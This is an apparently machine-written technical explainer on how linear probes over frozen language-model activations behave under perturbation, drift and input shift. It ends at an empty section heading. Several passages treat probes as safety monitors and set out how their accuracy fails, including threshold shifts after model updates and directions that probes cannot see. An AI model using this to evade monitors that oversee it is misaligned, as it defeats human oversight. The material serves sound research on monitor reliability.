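# Robustness of linear probes on frozen representations under perturbation and drift

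## What is a linear probe, and what does it mean for its input to move?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of an input from a neural network's internal activations. For example, a probe on a language model might predict whether a user's request is harmful, or whether a statement in it is true. A researcher builds a probe without changing the network. They run labelled examples through it, record the numbers it computes at some intermediate point, and fit a weighted sum of those numbers that separates the two classes.

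The term dates from Alain and Bengio (2016). *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* fitted linear classifiers at many layers of image-recognition networks and suggested thinking of them as thermometers, which take readings in many places without changing what they measure. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer probed.

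Probes have since come into use as monitors as well as research tools. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a linear probe that screens all of a model's traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges for further review, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a similar two-stage screen against cyberattacks. An operator who relies on such a probe fixes its weights and threshold once. Afterwards, engineers may store the activations in a lower-precision number format, users may send new kinds of prompts, and the developer may update the model. Each of these changes moves the probe's input, and the operator needs to know whether the probe is still accurate.

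Interpretation also depends on stability. Finding that truth is "encoded" along some direction means much less if a small change to the activations reverses the probe's output. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that a property can be readable from the activations without the network ever using it, so even a very stable probe may be detecting a leftover of earlier processing.

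### The vector a probe reads

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector of numbers per token through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer adds something to that vector and does not replace it, which is why, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, people call the running sum the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling between steps, layer ℓ computes

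h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

The attention term brings in information from other tokens. The MLP term is the output of a small network inside the layer that processes each token's vector separately. Each layer adds both terms to the residual stream, so the stream at any layer equals the vector that entered the first layer plus everything the layers have added since. A change made early on stays in this sum and also alters what later layers compute from it.

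The representation h is the vector of d activations that the probe receives from one layer. Each token in the prompt has its own vector at that layer, so the researcher also has to choose which to use. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) averages the vectors of the last eight tokens, and d ranges from 3,584 to 5,120 across its models. Many other experiments use only the last token's vector.

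### Score, boundary and margin

A probe has a weight vector w, with one weight per coordinate, and an offset b. It computes the score w·h + b and answers "positive" if the score exceeds a threshold, by default zero. (Any other threshold t comes to the same thing as a threshold of zero with the offset b − t.)

Suppose a network's representations have only two coordinates, and a probe has weights w = (3, 4) and bias b = −10. The representation h = (4, 2) gets the score 3·4 + 4·2 − 10 = 10, so the probe classifies it as positive. The representation h = (1, 1) gets −3 and is classified as negative. The boundary is the line where the score is zero, 3h₁ + 4h₂ = 10. With thousands of coordinates, the boundary is a hyperplane, and the score is computed in the same way.

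Doubling both w and b doubles every score without changing any answers, so the score alone does not measure distance from the decision boundary. Dividing the score's absolute value by the length of w gives that distance, called the margin, |w·h + b| / ‖w‖. Here ‖w‖ = 5, so (4, 2) has a margin of 2 and (1, 1) has a margin of 0.6.

Adding (−1.2, −1.6), a vector of length 2 that points straight at the boundary, moves the first point to (2.8, 0.4), where the score is zero. Adding (−4, 3), a vector of length 5 that runs parallel to the boundary, moves the original point to (0, 5), where the score is still 10. Only the part of a movement along the probe direction w/‖w‖ changes the score. The margin is the length of the shortest movement that can reach the boundary.

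### Choosing the weights

Researchers mostly choose w in one of three ways. Logistic regression is the usual default. It turns the score into a probability and looks for the weights that make the correct labels most probable, with a penalty on large weights. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, the objective that *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) gives for its probes reduces to minimising

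(1/N) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + ‖w‖²/(4C)

where a smaller C means a stronger penalty. The problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio noted for their own probes, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

A difference-of-means probe sets w, without any search, to the mean representation of the positive class minus that of the negative class. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) puts the boundary midway between the two classes' mean scores. A maximum-margin classifier, or linear support vector machine, places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Where the classes overlap, it minimises a penalty on examples that are too close to the boundary or on the wrong side.

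These methods can find very different directions. Suppose the class means differ by (2, 1), and within each class the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 2 and the second of 0.5, with no correlation. The difference of means puts most of its weight on the first coordinate, where the means are further apart but each class is also more spread out. If both classes are Gaussian, logistic regression with plenty of data and no penalty finds the direction (0.5, 4), about 56° from the difference of means. It ranks a random positive example above a random negative one 94% of the time, compared with 81% for the difference of means.

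Probes fitted to real representations differ in a similar way. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) fitted all three kinds of probe to tell rhetorical questions from sincere ones. The logistic and maximum-margin directions were nearly the same, with a cosine close to 1, though the team had first compressed the representations to 64 coordinates, which may have left the two less room to differ. The cosine between either of them and the difference of means was mostly below 0.7 on Twitter questions and around 0.5 on Reddit questions. On the Reddit data, all three separated the classes about equally well, but the examples that the difference of means ranked highest overlapped little with the other two probes' top-ranked examples. Two probes that score equally well on a test set can therefore respond quite differently to the same movement.

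The direction that best separates two classes can differ from the direction that represents the feature of interest. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a case in which a second feature lies at an oblique angle to truth. Logistic regression then tilts away from the truth direction to cancel the interference, while the difference of means still points along it. In the paper's experiments, the two methods were about equally accurate, but the difference-of-means directions had more influence on the model's outputs.

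Researchers commonly standardise the coordinates before fitting a probe. They subtract each coordinate's mean over the training examples and divide by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate dominates merely because its numbers are large. If the weights (3, 4) apply to standardised coordinates whose original standard deviations were 10 and 0.5, the same probe has weights (0.3, 8) in raw coordinates and gives every example the same score. But a score of 10 corresponds to a margin of 2 in standardised units and about 1.25 in raw units, so a margin must be in the same coordinates as the movement it is compared with. The training means and standard deviations are also part of the probe, and Tsatsos keeps them when applying a probe unchanged to another model.

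### What can move

"Frozen" representations come from a language model whose weights stay fixed while the probe trains, though the weights can change afterwards. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) compares seven checkpoints from the pretraining of one model. Each checkpoint was frozen for probing, but the weights changed between checkpoints. Similarly, the developer of a commercial model can freeze it for a probe in March and fine-tune it in April.

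A perturbation is a vector added to a single representation while the network stays the same. Rounding is a common example. The 16-bit format bfloat16 can store numbers between 4 and 8 only in steps of 1/32, so an activation of 5.27 becomes 5.28125. The perturbation is the vector of rounding errors in all d activations.

Drift is a change in the representations of the same inputs because the model itself has changed. Tsatsos compared four base models with DeepSeek's distilled versions of them, which had been fine-tuned on reasoning text from a stronger model. On the same prompt, the cosine similarity between the base and distilled models' activations was 0.79 to 0.96. For some other checkpoints, updated using only reinforcement learning, it was at least 0.9998, so updates can differ greatly in how much they change activations. A fixed probe that loses accuracy because of drift is called stale.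 Rounding the network's weights, as opposed to its activations, also counts as drift here because it changes the model.

In an input shift, the model stays the same but the kind of input changes. For example, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and found that existing probe designs trained on short prompts did not generalize to very long ones.

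Perturbation and drift also differ mathematically from input shift, because each input has a representation before and after the change. Subtracting one from the other gives a displacement that can be compared with the margin. An input shift usually has no such pairs. A long prompt, for example, is not a displaced copy of a short one. The shift changes the distribution of representations as a whole, so the margins of the old examples may be a poor guide to the margins of the new ones.

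### Measuring the damage

Accuracy at a fixed threshold is the share of examples that fall on the correct side of the boundary. This is the accuracy an operator sees in use, and it depends on the threshold. Kramár and colleagues choose their threshold on validation data by minimising a weighted combination of false alarms and misses.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", involves no threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Class separation, written d′, is the distance between the two classes' mean scores divided by the spread within a class. If the scores of both classes follow Gaussian curves of equal spread, the two measures are linked. Draw one score from each class and subtract: the difference averages d′ spreads and has a spread of its own √2 times as large, so it is positive with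 probability

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Tsatsos uses the inverse of this formula to turn measured AUCs into separations.

A probe's accuracy can fall while its AUC stays the same. Suppose positive examples score +1 on average and negative ones −1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class and equally many examples of both. Then d′ is 2, AUC is 0.92, and a threshold of zero classifies 84% of examples correctly. If a movement lowers every score by 2, the ranking doesn't change, so neither does d′ or AUC, but accuracy drops to 58% because most positive examples now score below the threshold. Lowering the threshold by 2 restores the original accuracy.

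AUC can also fall while accuracy stays the same. Suppose the positive examples have scores of 3, 1 and −1, and the negative ones have scores of −2, −3 and −4. Five of the six are on the correct side of zero, and AUC is 1. If the positive example at −1 drops to −5, accuracy is still five in six, but AUC falls to 0.67.

AUC is also insensitive to changes in class separation near the top of its scale. Under the Gaussian formula, a probe with an AUC of 0.99 that loses a tenth of its class separation still has an AUC of 0.98. When every positive example scores above every negative one, most of the gap between the classes can disappear while AUC stays at 1, even though a much smaller perturbation would then be enough to mix them.

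In practice, a shift in the inputs often harms both a probe's threshold and its ranking. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a set of prompts in which the safe ones contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"), and set a threshold that caught 90% of its unsafe prompts. On toxic prompts from another collection, OR-Bench, that threshold caught only 19% to 34%, because these prompts received lower scores. The default threshold of zero caught 59% to 81% of them, but it also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that merely sounded harmful. The ranking was also worse, with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench compared with 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest, and changing the threshold cannot improve AUC.

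## How far can a representation move before the prediction changes?

For a single prediction of a linear probe, this question has an exact answer. The probe computes the score s = w·h + b and answers according to its sign. If a perturbation δ moves the representation from h to h + δ, the new score is

w·(h + δ) + b = s + w·δ

so the score changes by exactly w·δ. To change the prediction, w·δ has to have the opposite sign to s and be at least as large.

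Moving a representation by δ changes a linear probe's score s by w·δ, where w is the probe's weight vector. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖‖δ‖. If ‖δ‖ is less than the margin, |s|/‖w‖, then |w·δ| is less than |s|, so the score keeps its sign and the prediction stays the same, whatever the direction of δ.

This bound is also tight, meaning that some perturbation exactly as long as the margin does reach the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the formula for it:

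δ* = −(s/‖w‖²) w

If a linear probe with weight vector w gives a representation the score s, the shortest perturbation that brings the score to zero is −sw/‖w‖². Its dot product with w is −s, and its length is |s|/‖w‖. Any further step in the same direction changes the prediction. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *SynBench* that finding the shortest such perturbation is a hard optimisation problem for nonlinear classifiers. *DeepFool* only approximates it, by repeatedly treating the classifier as linear.

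For the earlier probe with w = (3, 4) and b = −10, the point (4, 2) has a score of 10, and the formula gives (−1.2, −1.6) as the movement that takes it to the boundary. Every point less than 2 away from (4, 2) gets the same prediction as (4, 2).

### Rescaling

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes the raw score but not the predictions. The margin also stays the same, because the factor cancels. Some papers, however, call the raw score a margin. *Geometry-Lite* (2026), a method for detecting unsafe prompts, fits a logistic regression at each layer of a language model and uses its signed score as the "linear margin". A prompt can have the same score at two layers but be much closer to the boundary at one of them, because the two weight vectors differ in length.

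Rescaling the coordinates changes the margin. If all coordinates become ten times larger and the weights ten times smaller, every score stays the same but every margin becomes ten times larger. Margins from different layers or models are therefore hard to compare unless they are put on a common scale. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide the margin by the length of the input, and Ko and colleagues divide it by half the distance between the class means.

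### Other measures of size

Length is a natural measure for a perturbation that could point anywhere. Rounding, by contrast, changes every coordinate by a limited amount. If no coordinate changes by more than ε, then

|w·δ| ≤ Σ|wⱼ||δⱼ| ≤ ε Σ|wⱼ|

and the prediction is safe as long as ε is less than |s|/Σ|wⱼ|. The worst case moves every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight. In the example the limit is 10/7, or about 1.43, and subtracting 1.43 from both coordinates does bring the score to zero. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) computes both limits for each example, dividing by the length of the weight vector for one and by the sum of absolute weights for the other.

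The two limits can differ by a larger factor as the number of coordinates d grows, because Σ|wⱼ| can be as large as √d‖w‖. With 4,096 coordinates and weights of equal size, the factor is 64, so a margin of 2 protects against a change of only about 0.03 in every coordinate at once. That can be enough to cover rounding. In bfloat16, rounding moves an activation smaller than 8 in absolute value by at most 1/64. If all 4,096 activations are that small, rounding them cannot change the prediction when the margin is above 1. Larger activations have larger rounding errors, and the limit on |w·δ| is then Σ|wⱼ|eⱼ, where eⱼ is the largest possible error in coordinate j.

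A third measure takes account of how representations usually vary. Let Σ now stand for a covariance matrix, and measure a perturbation by √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), which counts a movement as small if it runs in a direction where variation is large. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to Σ^(1/2)w and Σ^(−1/2)δ gives the distance to the boundary as

|s| / √(wᵀΣw)

Suppose the first coordinate of the example has a standard deviation of 2, the second has one of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. The distance is then 10/√40, or about 1.58, and the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary is (−3, −0.25). Almost all of the change is in the first coordinate, even though the second has the larger weight. An advantage of this distance is that it stays the same when a coordinate's units change, as long as the covariance is converted too.

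All three are cases of one rule, which Mangasarian (1997) gives in closed form in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*. The distance to the boundary is |s| divided by the dual norm of w, which is the largest value of w·δ among perturbations δ of size one. *Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference* (2026) extends the idea to any set of movements that an auditor considers possible. For a positive prediction, the auditor finds the movement in the set that lowers the score most and divides s by that drop. The result is the factor by which the whole set would have to grow to touch the boundary. If nothing in the set lowers the score, the factor is infinite.

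### More than two classes

A linear classifier with several classes has one weight vector and one offset per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. It switches from class y to class j when the gap between their scores, s_y − s_j, falls to zero. That gap is itself a linear function of h with weight vector w_y − w_j, so the argument for two classes applies to each rival in turn. The margin is the smallest of the resulting distances:

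min over j ≠ y of (s_y − s_j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖

The class with the second-highest score does not always have the nearest decision boundary. If it scores 3 below the top class and the two weight vectors are 1 apart, the representation is 3 away from the boundary between them. If a third class scores 10 below the top class and its weight vector is 5 away from the top class's, that boundary is only 2 away. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same inequality for models that embed images and text in a common space. If an image's embedding lies within δ of a reference point, the gap between two classes' scores differs from the gap at that point by at most δ times the distance between the class vectors.

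### The share of predictions that a radius certifies

Each example has its own margin, so to describe a probe on a whole dataset, one can choose a radius r and compute the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly with a margin above r. No perturbation of length r or less can change these predictions. This certified share equals the accuracy at r = 0 and never rises as r grows. How fast it falls depends on how the margins are distributed, which can't be determined from the accuracy alone.

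In a set of four examples, the positives are at (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the negatives are at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). A probe with weights (1, 0) and no offset classifies all four correctly, each with a margin of 2. A probe with weights (1, 1) and no offset also classifies all four correctly, but two of the margins are about 2.12 and the other two are only 0.71. At a radius of 1, the certified share is 100% for the first probe and 50% for the second. At a radius of 2.1, it falls to 0% for the first probe and stays at 50% for the second.

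Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, repeatedly trained linear classifiers on the same frozen representations, varying only the random starting weights. They then searched within a fixed distance of each representation for a point where the prediction changed. On film reviews represented by BERT, an older language model, the classifiers' accuracies differed by at most half a percentage point, but the share of predictions the search could flip varied by 33 points. For one image network on chest X-rays, that share varied by only 6 points. Strengthening the penalty on large weights changed the average distance to the decision boundary but hardly changed accuracy, and the search flipped fewer predictions when that distance was larger.

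The search behind these flip rates raises the runner-up class's score, so it moves along that class's weight vector. The shortest route to the boundary instead runs along the difference between two classes' weight vectors. The flip rates are therefore not certified shares, and some of their variation may come from how closely the search direction matched the shortest route.

Accuracy and certified share can also conflict. The previous section compared two probes on Gaussian classes whose means differ by (2, 1), with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 in the two coordinates. With the boundary midway between the means and equally many examples of each class, the certified shares are:

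| Radius | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 87% | 73% |
| 0.4 | 65% | 65% |
| 1 | 25% | 53% |
| 1.5 | 6% | 42% |

Logistic regression relies on the second coordinate, where the classes overlap less but are also closer together. It makes fewer mistakes, but most of its correct predictions have small margins. Ko and colleagues derive the general form of this trade-off. When the spread within a class is the same in every direction, the linear classifier that is best without perturbations is also best against perturbations up to a given length. When the spread is unequal, the best boundary rotates as that length grows, which increases margins but lowers accuracy on unperturbed data. A later section discusses training probes to account for this trade-off, among other ways to make them more stable.

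The frozen network limits the margins any linear probe can achieve because it fixes the distances between representations. If a positive and a negative example have representations a distance D apart, no linear probe can classify both correctly with both margins above D/2. *CANDOR* (2026) applies a general version of this bound to medical images. If the two representations have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.98, they are 0.2 apart, so at least one of the margins is 0.1 or less. A probe may still classify both correctly, since the bound only restricts margins.

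### From representation to input

So far the perturbation has acted directly on the representation h, but an attacker usually controls the input. If a change in the input never moves h more than L times as far as the input moved, L is called a Lipschitz constant of the network. Dividing the margin by L gives a distance within which the input can move without changing the prediction.

A useful L is hard to find. The quick method multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the individual layers, which assumes that each layer's output always moves in the direction the next layer stretches most. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of this field, the product is typically far too large, so the certificates are correspondingly small. The problem is worse for transformers, because ordinary self-attention has no finite constant that holds for all inputs.

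Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, modified the architecture and constrained the weights to maintain a finite Lipschitz bound throughout training. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. When they relaxed the constraints enough to match the ordinary model, the bound rose to 10^264, so dividing any margin by it gives a certified radius of practically zero. Yet on one batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the constrained model was 160, against 148,480 in the ordinary one, so its behaviour was far from the worst case the bound allows. Certificates are also harder to apply to text because a prompt cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount, and replacing even a single token may move its vector much further than any such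 certificate covers.

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, avoid L altogether. Write h(x) for the representation of input x. For each input, they look for the allowed change δ that moves the representation furthest, and average these largest shifts over the dataset. This average, the adversarial sensitivity score, limits how much an attack can raise the classifier's loss:

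mean loss under attack − mean loss ≤ C · K · mean of max ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖

For the usual cross-entropy loss, C is 2 and K is the length of the longest class weight vector. This holds because the loss changes by at most twice the largest change in any class score, and by Cauchy–Schwarz a class score changes by at most the length of its weight vector times the size of the shift. A version for the whole population of inputs adds an error term that shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

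Their second result is that an input's prediction won't change if the largest shift in its representation is no greater than the multi-class margin given above. Unlike this criterion, the loss bound can improve without any prediction becoming more stable. For example, halving all the weights halves K and can narrow the gap in loss, but it changes no prediction. When the team penalised large weights in one of their probes, K fell from 4.4 to 2.1 and the rise in loss under attack fell from 0.74 to 0.46, but these drops alone don't show that more predictions had become stable.

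To test both results, the team took two image networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, one on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. They froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on three new tasks. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 network and up to 1/255 for the ImageNet network.

| Pretraining → new task | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share meeting the criterion | Sensitivity score |
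|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 → Fashion-MNIST | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-100 → Intel Image | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% | 1.05 |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% | 15.7 |
| ImageNet → Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 0% | 0% | 53.2 |
| ImageNet → Intel Image | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% | 2.75 |

Every image that met the criterion kept its prediction under attack, but many others did too. On CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 network, the criterion identified fewer than a third of the images that withstood the attack. The loss bound was even looser. The measured rise in loss, divided by C and K, was 12 to 55 times smaller than the sensitivity score that bounds it.

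The sensitivity score was more useful as a warning. It needs no labels, so an engineer can compute it before training any probe. The ImageNet network scored 1.27 on ImageNet images. Its score was many times higher on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST images, which were enlarged to fit the network, and the robustness from pretraining mostly did not transfer to them. The warning applies only while the network stays frozen. Fine-tuning the whole ImageNet network on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under attack from 16% to 38%, while fine-tuning the CIFAR-100 network on the same task cut it from 42% to 4%.

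Nern and colleagues found the largest shifts by searching, and a search can miss the true maximum, so meeting the criterion in practice is strong evidence but not a proof. The criterion is also loose because it compares the longest movement of the representation with the shortest distance to the boundary, and the two may point in quite different directions. If the representations before and after a change are both available, no bound is needed, since w·δ gives the exact change in score.

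### How much a longer search can find

When no useful bound exists, researchers attack the classifier and count the predictions that don't change. A successful attack proves that the boundary is no farther away than the length of the perturbation, but a failed one may only mean that the search stopped too early, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*. They trained linear classifiers on 42 frozen image networks and tested each on 994 images, allowing perturbations of up to 0.25 in length on pixel values between 0 and 1. With ViT-B/16, 60.1% of the correct predictions stayed correct after an attack of 10 steps, but only 8.4% did after one of 200 steps. With DINO ViT-S/16, the share fell by only 2 percentage points.

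To explain the difference, the team split the outcome for each image into parts. Let M be the gap between the score of the correct class and that of its closest rival on the unperturbed image. Let A be the largest reduction in this gap that an allowed perturbation would achieve if the whole network behaved linearly, which is the allowed length times the length of the gap's gradient. Dividing everything by A gives three numbers:

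- λ = M/A, the clean margin in units of the predicted reduction
- κ, the amount by which a single step in the predicted worst direction falls short of the prediction
- ρ, the further reduction that repeated search finds beyond that single step

The gap that remains after the attack, also divided by A, is λ + κ − 1 − ρ, and the prediction survives if this is positive. In a fully linear system κ and ρ are zero, and the condition becomes λ > 1, which is the margin bound again. Suppose instead that λ is 2 and κ is 0.3. The prediction survives a search that finds a ρ of 0.9, with 0.4 to spare, and fails if a longer search raises ρ to 1.5. Multiplying all scores by a constant leaves the three numbers unchanged. (Huang and colleagues call ρ "drift", although nothing about the model changes. "Search gain" avoids confusion with drift as defined earlier.)

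Across the 42 networks, the median search gain after 10 steps had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the loss of survival between 10 and 200 steps, and 0.882 on 11 further networks. The correlation was −0.006 for the survival rate after 10 steps and −0.020 for the median clean margin λ. If an engineer could run the 200-step attack on only 11 of the 42 networks, choosing those with the largest search gain would find 11 of the 17 networks that lose at least 20 points. Choosing those with the highest survival rates would find 5.

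The clean margin still matters when it is large enough. Four networks trained to resist attacks lost nothing between 10 and 200 steps, and they differed from ordinary networks of the same architecture mainly in having a much larger λ. For ordinary networks, even 200 steps can be too few. In five of them, a 500-step attack overturned 28% of the predictions that had survived 200 steps despite large κ and ρ, meaning that a large search gain had nearly closed a large shortfall.

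## Which directions of movement matter?

As the two-coordinate example in the first section showed, only the part of a movement that runs along the probe direction changes a probe's score. Write u for that direction. Any movement δ splits into a part along u and a part δ⊥ perpendicular to it:

δ = (u·δ)u + δ⊥, where u·δ⊥ = 0

The score changes by w·δ = ‖w‖(u·δ), which does not depend on δ⊥. For example, with weights (3, 4), adding (−4000, 3000) to a representation leaves the score unchanged. With 4,096 coordinates, only the component of δ along u affects the score, so movement within the 4,095-dimensional space perpendicular to u has no effect.

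Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, use the term "probe-invisible subspace" for the directions that affect no probe in a given set. Adding probes shrinks this subspace slowly. In a 4,096-dimensional layer, ten probes with linearly independent weight vectors leave 4,086 dimensions invisible, so the layer can change a great deal without changing any of the ten scores.

Movement perpendicular to the probe direction is only harmless if nothing processes the vector between the movement and the probe. Later layers can turn a perpendicular change at layer 10 into a change along the probe direction at layer 20. Rescaling every vector to length one can also change the score. If a representation moves from (1, 0) to (1, 3), a probe with weights (1, 0) gives both vectors a score of 1. After rescaling, the second vector becomes about (0.32, 0.95), and its score drops to about 0.32.

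### Random directions

Suppose a movement of fixed length is equally likely to point in any direction, and let v be the unit vector in that direction. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1 and by symmetry have the same average, so each averages 1/d. This holds for any choice of axes, including one whose first axis is u, so (u·v)² averages 1/d and u·v is typically about 1/√d in size.

A random direction therefore has a typical effect √d times smaller than the worst case. For d = 4,096 the factor is 64, so a representation with a margin of 2 would typically have to move about 128 in a random direction to reach the boundary. The actual distance varies a lot because u·v is nearly Gaussian in high dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. A random line through the representation meets the boundary within 33 times the margin in 5% of cases, and within 95 times the margin in half.

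An attacker may control some directions but not others. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out the worst case within a random subspace of m dimensions. Let Pu be the projection of u onto the subspace. The most harmful movement available runs along Pu and has to be 1/‖Pu‖ times as long as the margin. By the same symmetry argument, ‖Pu‖² averages m/d, so the length needed is about

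√(d/m) × margin

Setting m = 1 gives the random-direction case again, and m = d gives the worst case. Even a small subspace removes most of the protection. With 41 of 4,096 dimensions (1%), the factor drops from 64 to 10.

The theorem also implies that, for two classes, the true length has a 90% probability of being within about 15% of this estimate once m reaches 250. For a single random direction, the bounds are much looser, from 0.3√d to 33√d margins. Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four image networks, whose decision boundaries are curved. Even in subspaces with a hundredth of the image's dimensions, the smallest perturbation that changed a network's classification was on average within 10% of the length given by the formula.

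However, real movement rarely lies in a random subspace. If the subspace contains u, the factor is 1 no matter how few dimensions it has. Movement within a subspace perpendicular to u cannot change the prediction, which matters for the projection filters in a later section.

### Movements shared by all examples

**Translation.** Adding the same vector t to every representation changes every score by w·t. The first section gave an example of such a shift, which left AUC unchanged but lowered accuracy from 84% to 58%. In general, if the classes are equally large, with Gaussian scores centred d′/2 standard deviations on either side of the threshold, a shift of c standard deviations changes the accuracy to

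½[Φ(d′/2 + c) + Φ(d′/2 − c)]

In that example, d′ and c were both 2. A shift of 4 would have brought accuracy down to 50%, or chance.

Something close to this happens in practice. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of benign prompts and kept those thresholds when they updated the model. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison. For Gaussian scores, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations would cause that rise. However, the updates were not pure translations, and Shire and Kim needed the changes in both the mean and the spread of the scores to account for the new rates.

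**Scaling.** Multiplying every representation by a positive factor c changes the score to c(w·h) + b, which again leaves the ranking the same. The prediction is positive when w·h exceeds −b/c instead of −b. Scaling therefore acts like a change of threshold, and has no effect on predictions if b is zero. With weights (3, 4) and b = −10, halving the representation (4, 2) puts it on the boundary, and doubling (1, 1) changes its score from −3 to 4.

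Slight scaling can greatly reduce a probe's accuracy when the representations have a large common mean. Suppose the class means are at 39 and 41 along the probe direction, with the boundary at 40. Scaling all representations up by 5% moves the means to 40.95 and 43.05, both on the positive side. If each coordinate has its own scaling factor, the ranking of examples by probe score can change too, because this is equivalent to multiplying each probe weight by a different number.

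**Rotation.** A rotation can reduce AUC even when the classes keep their shape. Suppose each class forms a round Gaussian cloud, with standard deviation s in every direction, and the class means are a distance D apart. A probe that points from one mean to the other has a class separation of D/s. Now rotate both clouds so that the line between the means makes an angle θ with the probe direction. Along that direction, the means are only D cos θ apart. The spread is still s, because a round cloud is equally wide from every side. The class separation is therefore

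d′(θ) = (D/s) cos θ

and the fixed probe keeps a share cos θ of it. Tsatsos uses this rule as a reference point for updated models, in which he measured rotations of 17° to 35°. Combined with AUC = Φ(d′/√2), it gives the following values:

| Angle | Share of separation kept | AUC, if 0.90 before | AUC, if 0.99 before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 98% | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 30° | 87% | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 45° | 71% | 0.82 | 0.95 |
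| 60° | 50% | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 90° | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Moderate rotations do little harm because the cosine of the angle changes slowly near zero. Beyond 90°, the probe ranks the classes in reverse order. A rotation about the origin also moves the midpoint between the classes, which can put the threshold in the wrong place even when AUC has barely changed.

Translation, scaling and rotation are all invertible affine maps, h′ = Ah + t, so they destroy no information. A probe with weights w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw and offset b′ = b − w′·t gives every moved representation the same score as before. The model's behaviour need not change, since its output layer can compensate in the same way. Lee and Kondor prove that, under standard conditions, two models with identical output scores have final-layer representations that differ by an invertible affine map. So a fixed probe could, in principle, drop to chance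 on a new model that behaves just like the old one.

### Uneven spread

Real representations vary far more in some directions than in others. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) found that the variance in layer 8 of Llama-2-7B was 25,570 along the direction of greatest variance, but 3.83 and 0.021 along the directions of two probes they fitted to that layer to predict people's birth years.

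The unevenness comes partly from the network. Residual streams contain a few coordinates with very large values, as Tsatsos notes, and these dominate the overall variance. Having few training examples also contributes. If a researcher fits a probe with 4,096 coordinates to 450 prompts, the differences between prompts of the same class span at most 448 dimensions. In the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 3,648, the training examples within each class do not vary, although new prompts may.

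For a probe direction u, let Δ be the vector between the class means and Σ the covariance within each class. The class separation is

d′ = |u·Δ| / √(uᵀΣu)

In round clouds the denominator is the same for every u, and the cos θ rule follows. In uneven clouds, a rotation changes the denominator as well, so the angle alone does not determine the loss. Take the Gaussian classes from earlier sections, whose means differ by (2, 1) and whose standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, and rotate them by 30° in either direction:

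| Fixed probe | AUC before | After 30° clockwise | After 30° anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Difference of means | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The cos θ rule would give 0.91 and 0.78 for these starting values. The logistic direction starts 56° away from the line between the means. Rotating the classes clockwise increases that angle to 86°, where the two means nearly coincide along the probe direction. The difference-of-means probe improves under the same rotation because the widest axis of the clouds turns away from that probe's direction.

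### Why the choice of weights affects sensitivity

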